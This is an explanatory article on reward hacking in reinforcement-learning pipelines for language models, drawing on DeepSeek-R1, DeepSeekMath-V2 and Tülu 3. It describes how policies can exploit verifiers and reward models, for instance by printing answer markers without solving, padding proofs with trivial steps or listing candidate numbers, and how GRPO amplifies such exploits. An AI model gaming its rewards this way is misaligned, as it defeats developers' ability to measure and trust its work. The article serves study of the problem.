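# Reward hacking reported in openly documented reinforcement-learning pipelines

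## How reinforcement learning rewards a language model, and what makes a pipeline open

In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of a computer system's attempts at a task a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict the next word across trillions of words of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics, programming or conversational manner.

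The reward is a stand-in for what the developer wants. People can't carefully judge millions of answers, so developers use something a computer can calculate, such as whether the final number matches an answer key, whether a program passes its tests, or what score a second neural network assigns. These measures are imperfect, and a model can learn to score well on them without doing what the developer wants. Researchers call this reward hacking. Most developers publish little about how they train their models, but a few have published enough to show where reward hacking happened. Much of that record comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on its reasoning model R1, and from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, on its model families Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

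### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. At each step, the policy answers every question in a batch several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. A scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The next step starts from the changed policy. The policy never receives a worked solution to copy, so the scores are its only information about what the developer wants.

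A scorer can be a reward model, a verifier or an LLM judge. A reward model is a neural network trained to rate answers, usually on rankings by people or other models. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer against a reference, a rule or a set of tests. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers according to a written prompt. One pipeline may use several of these. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a mathematics verifier that compares the answer with a reference by symbolic algebra and returns 1 or 0, a code verifier that runs test cases, and a set of functions that check whether an answer obeys every formal constraint in the prompt. For general chat, they use a judge that gives a score from 0 to 1 and has a reference answer for only some prompts. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual name for training on verifier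 output, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward as the unweighted sum of two parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right markers.

A raw reward tells the algorithm little. A score of 1 on a question that the policy always gets right is no news, while a 1 on a question it nearly always fails is worth a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1 and the starting point for Olmo 3's, handles this by scoring each answer against the other answers to the same question:

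advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards spread around their mean. The algorithm raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a second network of about the policy's size to predict the reward still to come, and uses that prediction to compute the advantage. PPO also applies the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, to the reward at each token, while GRPO puts it in the training objective. DeepSeek compared the two methods in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and found that PPO came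 close to GRPO on a mathematics benchmark after careful tuning. The reason to prefer GRPO was mostly that it needed fewer computing resources.

The KL penalty is the standard way to keep a policy from drifting towards odd outputs that score well. It penalises the policy for departing from a reference model, normally an earlier version of the policy itself, and a weight, beta, sets the strength of the penalty. A policy kept near a sensible starting point has less room to drift into strange text. DeepSeek set beta to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore restrained drift within each 400-step stretch but put no fixed limit on drift over the whole run. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty to let the policy move more freely, and they state that this led neither to over-optimisation nor to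 unstable training.

GRPO also limits changes to the policy through clipping, which caps how much credit the objective gives for making a token (a word or piece of a word) more probable than it was when the policy produced the answer. DeepSeek reports that a tight cap blocks much of the learning, while a loose one can make training unstable. The company chose a loose cap for R1.

### One exploit among sixteen answers

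Suppose the policy answers one hard question 16 times, which is the group size in DeepSeek's runs. Fifteen answers are wrong and score 0. The sixteenth is also wrong, but it happens to trigger a flaw in the verifier and scores 1. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The exploit's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about +3.87. Each of the other answers gets (0 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about −0.26.

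The algorithm therefore pushes the exploit up fifteen times as hard as it pushes any one of the honest failures down. The next time a similar question comes round, the exploit may turn up in two or three of the sixteen answers, and the arithmetic runs again:

| Answers using the exploit, out of 16 | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
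| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none left) |

As exploits become more common, each one gets a smaller positive advantage, but more of them are reinforced. The remaining honest attempts get increasingly negative advantages, reaching −3.87 when only one is left. Once all sixteen answers use the exploit, every advantage is zero, so the group's rewards do not move the policy away from it.

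Every number would be the same if the sixteenth answer were the one correct solution instead of a cheat, and the method is meant to amplify rare correct solutions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the trade-off in dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages in groups where the rewards hardly vary. Some researchers remove the division because they consider it a bias. Removing it puts less weight on questions that the policy almost always fails, where a few correct answers may be the most useful in the batch.

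Ettinger and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation for Olmo 3. In the example, their formula would give the exploit about +0.94 and each of the others −0.06. These values are smaller, but they have the same signs as before, and the exploit's is still fifteen times the size of each of the others. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the definition of the standard deviation also matters a little. In the example, dividing by 15 instead of 16 when calculating it changes +3.87 to +3.75.

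An exploit's advantage also depends on how many of the other answers are correct, so exploits gain most on questions the model rarely solves legitimately. If seven of the other fifteen answers had been correct, eight answers, including the exploit, would have scored 1, and each would have had an advantage of +1.00.

At DeepSeek's setting, the KL penalty would do little about any of this. If the policy became ten times as likely as the reference model to give the exploit, DeepSeek's formula would penalize that answer by about 0.0014.

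Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the samples for a question succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. Even an obvious flaw in a verifier is harmless until an answer triggers it. This is weak protection over a long training run. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, so an exploit that the policy produces once in a million answers should appear about five times.

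An exploit that appears five times may still have no lasting effect. R1-Zero's training went through its questions only 1.6 times, so a flaw that affects a single question can influence the model only once or twice. Exploits spread when they work on a whole class of questions, because a model that learns one in one batch can earn reward with it in later batches.

### Reward hacking and three things near it

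Reward hacking means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward, without doing what the developer meant the reward to measure. For example, a verifier might search the last line of an answer for the reference number. A policy that ends every answer with a list of the whole numbers from 0 to 999 would then score 1 on every question whose reference number is in the list, without solving any of them.

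DeepSeek defines the term in nearly the same way in the *Nature* supplement, but other papers differ. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) requires that the policy maximise the stand-in while the true objective goes down. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also counts behaviour that only bypasses the objective. The sixteen answers above were all wrong, so the policy gets no worse at that question as the exploit takes over, and only the wider definition covers the case. The wider definition is therefore more useful for reading training reports, where the interesting exploits often begin on questions that the model could not answer anyway.

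*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a stand-in reward is safe from hacking only if it or the true objective gives everything the same score. The proof establishes when exploits exist, but whether a particular training run will reach one depends on what the policy samples.

Over-optimisation means training against a reward past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to courteous replies to customers. For the first thousand steps, the replies become more courteous and customers are happier. After that, the replies become more courteous but less helpful, so satisfaction drops while the reward keeps rising. It would be hard to call any one of these replies a cheat. Over-optimisation describes how reward and quality change over training, while reward hacking describes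 how particular answers earned their scores. The two often occur together, because a spreading exploit is one of the things that can make reward rise without quality.

Verifier error is a wrong decision by the verifier, whether or not the policy relies on it. Suppose an answer key lists 14 where the correct answer is 41. An attempt that reaches 14 by mistake scores 1, which is a false positive (the verifier accepts a wrong answer), and a correct attempt scores 0. GRPO will reinforce the mistake, but only on that question, and the policy learns no strategy that it can use on others.

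A policy can exploit verifier error when the error is systematic. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes training runs on a one-billion-parameter Ai2 model using a verifier deliberately broken in this way. The verifier returns 1 whenever the response contains the markers that close the reasoning and enclose an answer, and it never checks the answer. A policy that keeps doing the mathematics can still benefit from this error, but it is hacking only if it gives up the mathematics and just prints the markers.

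Test-set contamination is a fault in the evaluation in which the questions used to test the finished model have already appeared in its training text, so the score reflects memory. For example, if a web page in that text reproduces a 30-question competition with its answers, the model may later get 28 of the questions right. That score is worthless as a measure of skill, even though the reward was sound and the policy exploited nothing.

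Contamination can also make a useless reward look effective. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which models had seen the test questions before reinforcement learning began. Spurious rewards, which have no relation to correctness, then raised scores as much as true rewards did.

Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings of words. DeepSeek deleted training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone. It concedes that such a filter misses paraphrases and that tests from before 2024 may be contaminated. A test published after training gives better evidence, and DeepSeek used one, the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. R1 solved 75 per cent of it, against 79.8 per cent of the 2024 edition. The drop is small enough that memorisation is unlikely to be the main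 explanation for R1's scores.

These four problems require different evidence. Establishing reward hacking requires reading the answers that scored well. Establishing over-optimisation requires repeatedly measuring something other than the reward during training. Rerunning the verifier on answers of known quality is enough to establish verifier error. Establishing contamination requires either the training text or a test that is newer than the model.

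### Three degrees of openness

Whether an outsider can get that evidence depends on what the developer releases. A closed developer offers the model through a product or a paid interface but keeps the weights, data and training code private. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lambert and colleagues use for comparison, are closed models. Outsiders can query the finished model, but they must rely on the developer's account of its training. When Tülu 3 came out, Lambert and colleagues found that no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released that model's post-training data as of 20 November 2024.

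An open-weight developer lets anyone download the weights, usually publishes a report, and keeps the full training data and code private. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model with more detailed documentation than most. DeepSeek gives its reward formulas, batch sizes, KL weight and the number of training questions in each subject. It has released weights for R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them and a sample of data. Its list of releases contains no training code, full data set, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) or reward model. A reader can test whether the final model has a bad habit, but cannot see when the habit began or how it was scored during training.

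A fully open release includes what less open releases leave out. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the materials released for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, which are the weights, full training data, code and recipes, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is similarly open.

Lambert and colleagues call Tülu 3 fully open, and the label fits its post-training (everything after the first long stage of text prediction). Ai2 has published the data and the code, and its *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists a checkpoint for each stage and the reward model for download. But Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model by Meta. Outsiders cannot search that model's pretraining text for test questions, so they cannot rule out contamination even if they inspect Tülu 3's verifiers completely.

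Checking a result can be expensive even with access to the pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the work on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Few readers will repeat that, but post-training took only about nine of those days. Because the checkpoints are public, an outsider can start at that stage, or rerun a verifier on saved answers for almost nothing.

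Openness is also different from candour. A team can release every file and write only two lines about what went wrong, while a closed company can describe an exploit in detail but release nothing that others could use to check the description. For every reported case of reward hacking, readers therefore need to ask both what happened and what they can check, whether the source is a closed developer's account, an open-weight report or a fully open release.

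## DeepSeek-R1 and the exploitation of learned reward models

DeepSeek gave its account of reward hacking across three versions of *DeepSeek-R1*. The first, a preprint from January 2025, explains in one sentence why R1-Zero's training used no neural reward model. DeepSeek had found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining it would take extra resources and complicate the pipeline. The *Nature* version of September 2025 has a supplement with a short section on reward hacking and a graph of one training run. The January 2026 revision of the preprint describes how DeepSeek limited its use of reward models in the final R1.

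The sentence from January 2025 is about reward models that would have scored reasoning in mathematics and code, but the graph shows a reward model that scored the policy's replies to general requests for helpfulness. Anyone who cites R1 as proof that learned rewards fail for reasoning is therefore relying on evidence from a different task.

### The rewards behind R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, but trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on both reasoning tasks and general requests. It used learned reward models only in this last stage.

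DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. DeepSeek checked mathematics answers against references and programs against hidden tests. The science questions are multiple choice, with four to eight options. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

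DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to handle general requests such as role-play, whose quality no rule can judge. These requests also included creative writing, editing and factual questions. The supplement lists 66,000 questions for helpfulness and another 12,000 for harmlessness. The revised preprint also gives the figure 66,000, but as the number of answer pairs used to train the helpfulness model, so it is unclear whether the same questions served both purposes.

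The preferences in those pairs came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model. Under the judging prompt, the judge must first write its own answer and then compare two candidate answers with it. It must correct mistakes, consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, and return one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". In the usual method of training a reward model on such comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 means a chance of about 88 per cent. Once trained, the reward model can score a single answer on its own.

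The helpfulness reward is two steps removed from human judgment, because V3's judgments replace people's and the reward model imitates V3. Either step can introduce a bias. For example, if V3 slightly preferred replies with headings, the reward model would learn to reward headings, and reinforcement learning would then produce more of them than V3 preferred.

Length may be another weak point of the helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek trained it on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit on what it scored during reinforcement learning, so it could have scored sequences longer than any in its training data. The supplement does not report how often answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, or whether the policy earned higher rewards when they did.

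DeepSeek's main safeguard was to use learned rewards only briefly. According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, the last round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general requests and their learned rewards only in the final 400. In its list of limitations, DeepSeek explains that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. For tasks without a reliable signal, it relied on supervised examples made with human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

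### The helpfulness run

The graph in the *Nature* supplement covers about 700 training steps. The score from the helpfulness model trends upwards, on an axis from 3.0 to 5.0, while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. The programming axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, where 1 would mean solving every problem at the first attempt, so the decline is at most eight percentage points.

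DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking that exploits biases in the helpfulness reward model, and says it can worsen performance on complex reasoning tasks.

The graph is compatible with that explanation but does not establish it, because Codeforces problems do not measure helpfulness. To show over-optimisation of the helpfulness reward, DeepSeek would have to show that helpfulness itself stopped improving, for instance by having people rate replies from steps 100, 300 and 700. Training adjusts the same weights for all tasks, so a policy could become more helpful at editing letters and worse at programming in the same run. That would produce the same two curves even with a perfect helpfulness reward.

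The section shows none of the high-scoring replies, so readers cannot tell whether the policy learned to flatter, pad its answers, use a certain layout or do something else. It also omits the model's size, the other rewards active in the run and the strength of the KL penalty. The most useful addition would be a control run on the same general requests with a better reward. If programming skill fell in that run too, the choice of requests would be a more likely cause than the reward.

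Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps because they don't have the reward model or checkpoints from the run. But DeepSeek has published the judging prompt, so a well-funded group could label its own pairs, train a similar reward model and look for exploits. This would show how this sort of reward can fail, but not what happened in DeepSeek's run.

The released model gives some reassurance about the 400-step limit. DeepSeek tested the checkpoint from just before the last round of reinforcement learning, which it calls Dev3, and the final R1:

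| Benchmark | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests, win rate) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, per cent solved) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, per cent solved) | 78.1 | 79.8 |

Programming improved over the whole round. But the first 1,300 steps used only reasoning tasks, so they may have raised the programming score before the last 400 steps lowered it. The table has no test result from step 1,300 to show whether this happened.

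The large gains on general requests are weaker evidence of improvement than equal gains in people's ratings would be. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both use a language model as the judge, and a language model also produced the preferences behind the helpfulness reward. If these models share a preference that people don't, a policy that exploits it will do well in training and on both benchmarks. This does not show that the gains are fake.

 

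### A loss in coding without an exploit

Another experiment in the supplement shows that a reward can lower programming scores even when the model doesn't exploit it. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning, typically Chinese and English, which made it hard to read. This was not reward hacking, because the rules rewarded correct answers in the right format, which R1-Zero gave, and DeepSeek had not asked for a single language.

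For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. It tested this reward on a seven-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. Consistency stayed stable over about 5,000 steps with the reward, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, but the LiveCodeBench score was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read.

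The language reward looks small beside the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO can amplify its effect. Suppose all sixteen answers to an easy question are correct, fifteen are entirely in English, and one has a tenth of its words in Chinese. The accuracy rewards are identical, so they cancel out. The language rewards are 1.0 for the fifteen English answers and 0.9 for the mixed one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in a group scored on accuracy alone. On questions that the policy always or never solves, only the language reward can distinguish the answers.

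The model in this experiment did what the reward was meant to measure, but its programming scores still fell slightly. A fall in programming scores is therefore a poor test for reward hacking, and it is the only harm that DeepSeek's graph of the helpfulness run shows.

### The argument for rules

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential" in the field, and the choice of rewards was a large part of its training method. DeepSeek argues that developers should use rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because learned reward models contain errors, models learn to exploit those errors during large-scale training, and repairing the reward model is expensive.

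Errors in a learned reward model usually have to follow a pattern that the policy can learn, such as higher scores for longer replies, before they make answers worse. Suppose instead that the score equals an answer's true quality plus random noise, that the two are independent and normally distributed, and that the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Selecting answers with higher scores then raises true quality by an average of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8 points, for every point of score, so quality rises less than the score but doesn't fall.

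The best-known measurements of reward model overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people rate answers throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked its scores from both models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

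They describe the curve with the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, which is the same measure of departure that the KL penalty uses. With d as its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The score is back to its starting level at log d = α/β, where d is e, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the peak came at step 400, the formula would have the policy lose its entire gain by about step 1,090. The formula fails near d = 0, and R1 differs from these small GPT-3 models in size and algorithm, so nobody should use it to date the peak in DeepSeek's run. It does show why a few hundred steps can separate a useful reward from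 a harmful one.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given divergence, and that its effect was similar to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that DeepSeek lost little by capping the number of steps instead of tightening the penalty. Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner. The gold score of a policy with six billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of a policy with 1.2 billion.

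Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, which raises the question of whether DeepSeek could have fixed its helpfulness model with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that this would be slow work. In that study, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and performance grew roughly as

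√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, moving the policy further brings no benefit. The natural logarithm of 66,000 is about 11.1. If data were the limit, multiplying the comparisons by 2.7, to about 179,000, would raise performance by only 4 per cent. Doubling it would take 66,000 to the fourth power, or about 19 billion billion comparisons. The study optimised by choosing the best of several answers or by reweighting the initial policy's answers, so its law may not carry over exactly to GRPO.

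There is good evidence that training finds the errors in preference-based rewards, though more of it comes from Gao and colleagues than from DeepSeek, whose graph has no equivalent of the gold score.

### Process reward models

There is much less evidence of reward hacking in the outcome and process reward models that DeepSeek-R1 discussed in January 2025. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step, so a solution with nine correct steps and one mistake gets credit for the nine. Scoring each step should help with hard problems, where a single score at the end gives the policy little information about what went wrong.

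DeepSeek lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons in the *Nature* supplement. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Deciding whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, introducing a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

DeepSeek presents no run, curve or example to support the word "inevitably". It cites Gao and colleagues, whose reward models scored whole answers for general preference, and who did not test step-by-step scores or mathematical reasoning. Their results make it reasonable to expect any fixed learned reward to be exploited under enough optimisation, but they cannot show that a process reward model becomes useless before it has helped. In their experiments, the gold score improved substantially before it fell.

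A policy could plausibly exploit a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. If a developer added up the step scores, the policy could pad its solution with trivially true steps, such as restating the question or noting that 2 + 2 = 4. Using the lowest step score instead would remove the reward for padding but might teach the policy to write as few checkable steps as possible. DeepSeek does not report whether its policy did anything like this.

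The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that process reward models were good at ranking several finished answers and at guiding a search. That fits with the evidence on over-optimisation. Choosing the best of n answers moves the effective policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. The reward model may select an answer that happens to exploit it, but selection doesn't make such answers more common in the next batch. Reinforcement learning does, because it trains the policy to produce more of the answers that score well. This difference remains even though Gao and colleagues caution against comparing the two methods by KL divergence alone, because reinforcement learning uses much more of it for the same improvement.

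DeepSeek concluded that the benefits of process reward models did not justify the extra computation in its experiments, but added that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work. This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that reward hacking is inevitable, and it is about as much as the report supports.

### What a retrained reward model would cost

A fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because the policy starts producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on newly labelled answers, but DeepSeek objects that this takes resources and complicates the pipeline.

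Compute cannot have been the main obstacle for the helpfulness model. One pass over its 66,000 pairs would take about 1.1 billion tokens if every answer ran to the maximum of 8,192. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers, or 5.3 billion tokens even at an average of 1,000 each. The labels came from a model, so DeepSeek could have produced more without hiring anyone. As a rough guide to the price, DeepSeek says that creating its supervised data took 5,000 processor-hours, or $10,000 of the $294,000 total for R1-Zero and R1.

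The added complexity is a better objection to retraining the reward model, because someone has to notice that the policy has found a flaw, decide when to retrain, and check that the new model has not introduced a different flaw. Rewards from before and after the change are also hard to compare. New labels from the same judge will not remove the judge's own biases. If V3 is biased toward headings, its new labels will be too.

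The burden is greater for process models because every step needs a label. DeepSeek's premise is therefore stronger for process models, on which it published no data, than for the kind of reward model in its graph.

### Where rules run out

Even if all three premises hold, rules are better than learned reward models only if their errors do less damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats learned reward models and binary verifiers as two versions of the same problem, since each compresses what people want into a simple signal that a policy can exploit. On R1's science questions, for example, a policy that guesses at random among four options earns full reward a quarter of the time, and the rule rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

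Rules still have an advantage. Guessing gets the policy no more reward than an honest attempt unless it has no better way to answer. A developer who finds a flaw in a rule can usually read the code and correct it, whereas a bias in a neural network is spread over billions of weights. But the contrast between rules and neural networks is less sharp than the January 2025 sentence implies, because DeepSeek now also counts a language model that checks short answers against a reference as resistant to hacking.

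The more serious limitation is that rules cover only some tasks. An outside researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* argues that reward-based training is imperfectly suited to people's reading preferences, which are subjective, whereas a computer can verify answers in mathematics and code. DeepSeek largely agrees. It calls reinforcement learning at scale an open challenge for tasks without a reliable reward, and warns that relying on reinforcement learning alone for ill-defined tasks can lead to reward hacking. Its advice to use rules therefore leaves most of what people ask of a language model to be trained with supervised examples and short reinforcement-learning runs.

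### A learned grader for proofs

Proofs fit neither category well. A proof is objectively valid or invalid, but matching a final answer can't show which. DeepSeek therefore excluded proofs from R1's training. Ten months after the R1 preprint, it returned to them with a learned grader.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. DeepSeek trained a language model as a verifier to find faults in proofs, and used it to reward a proof generator. The generator also earns reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. The paper presents the method as a way to overcome the limits of rewards based on final answers.

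The design addresses DeepSeek's earlier objections to learned rewards, including one about the verifier's errors. A verifier judged only on its overall mark could give a bad proof the right mark while citing faults that are not there. DeepSeek therefore added a check on the verifier's criticisms, which it calls meta-verification, and reports that this greatly reduced the number of invented faults. However, the check relies on another learned judgement.

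DeepSeek also updates the verifier during training. It alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the generator, so a weakness that the generator finds in one round may not persist into the next. As proofs become harder to check, DeepSeek spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new training labels, without human annotation. Retraining is therefore part of the method, although in January 2025 DeepSeek had given the burden of retraining as a reason to avoid neural reward models.

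DeepSeek reports strong results in competition mathematics. These results are good evidence against reward hacking to the extent that graders independent of the verifier marked the proofs, because a generator that had only learned to satisfy its verifier would do badly with those graders. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness. A mathematician can point to the line where a proof fails, and a verifier can learn from that correction, but two sensible readers may disagree about which of two poems is better without either being wrong.

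## Tülu 3 and over-optimisation against checkable rules

DeepSeek preferred rules to neural reward models because it expected a policy to find less to exploit in them. Ai2 had already described over-optimisation against rules in November 2024, two months before the R1 preprint. Its report on Tülu 3, in which Lambert and colleagues gave training against verifiers the name RLVR, includes a finding headed "Overoptimization Happens".

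The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) is still in use, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) defines the method by its "objective verifier". But an objective check can cover only a small part of what the user asked for, as it did for half of Tülu 3's RLVR prompts.

### The objective and the prompts

RLVR was the last of Tülu 3's training stages. Lambert and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on example answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy straight from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RLVR started from the DPO model and maximised the average value of

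v(x, y) − β KL[policy(y|x) ‖ reference(y|x)]

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. The verifier's reward v is 10 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. The reference model is the DPO model. The team settled on 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. They optimised with PPO, and an answer that reached the length limit without finishing incurred a penalty of 10.

Tülu 3's beta values look stricter than they are because the reward is 10 instead of 1. The released 8-billion-parameter (8B) model used a beta of 0.05, which restrains the policy about as much as 0.005 would with a reward of 1. For the 70B model, Tülu 3 gives beta as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another, so anyone repeating that run has to find the right value elsewhere.

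The training set had 29,946 prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What the verifier checks | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 7,473 | Whether the final number matches the reference | The working |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7,500 | Whether the final answer matches the reference | The working |
| Instructions with added constraints | 14,973 | Whether the answer obeys the constraint | Whether the answer carries out the instruction |

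For the last group, the team randomly sampled instructions from an earlier Ai2 training set and added constraints of the types used in IFEval, a benchmark of precise instruction following. There are 25 types, such as a minimum word count or a letter that must appear a certain number of times, and each has its own checking function.

A correct final number is decent evidence that the policy solved a word problem, but a policy can write the required number of paragraphs without answering the question.

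### Lower beta, more drift

Lambert and colleagues trained on each group of prompts separately, with beta between 0.01 and 0.1, and tried beta values as low as 0.001 in further experiments on GSM8K. Reward on the training prompts rose for all three groups, and training on each group produced models that beat the starting model on the matching test.

As beta fell, the policy drifted further from the starting model, and more drift usually came with a lower average score across the whole evaluation suite. In one set of GSM8K runs, the average dropped significantly. But the team also reports a comparison in which the run with the most drift had the highest average. Extra drift did not reliably increase reward on either kind of mathematics problem.

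The GSM8K runs only loosely fit the usual definition of over-optimisation. The policy improved at school mathematics, the skill the reward was meant to measure, while its average score on other skills fell. As in DeepSeek's helpfulness run, those other skills could have declined without the policy exploiting the reward. The policy went through the same 7,473 problems about 13 times. The runs on constraints are better suited to studying over-optimisation.

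### Which checkpoint to release

For the final runs, Lambert and colleagues combined all the prompts, tested the 8B policy every 100 steps, and released the checkpoint that did best overall on MATH and IFEval. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 per cent on GSM8K and 84.8 per cent on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests, which pulled down their averages. The released model has lower scores on both:

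| Test | Before RLVR | Released 8B model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | +3.3 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.1 | 55.0 | −1.1 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 64.4 | 64.8 | +0.4 |

(Elsewhere the team gives the averages as 64.7 and 65.1, because it uses different scores for one reasoning benchmark.)

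Combined scores on the three tests that RLVR targeted rose by 6.3 points, while those on the other nine fell by 1.6, so the small rise in the average comes entirely from the targeted tests. This is roughly what one would hope for from targeted training, but it leaves little room for further drift before the losses outweigh the gains.

Most of the fall in the safety score comes from one of its six parts, a set of 300 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), where the score dropped from 69.7 to 62.0. The reward did not involve refusals, so this looks more like the model losing behaviour it had learned earlier than exploiting the reward. DPO had already lowered the safety score by more, from 93.1 to 87.2.

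The released Tülu 3 checkpoint shows no sign of the training runs that did worse, which are known only because Lambert and colleagues mentioned them in their report. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's checkpoints, notes more generally that comparing a model only before and after RLVR would miss behaviour that rises early and falls later.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test scores also inflates those scores. IFEval has 541 prompts, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), so a gain of 1.3 points is about seven prompts. Picking the best of many checkpoints could produce part of that gain by chance.

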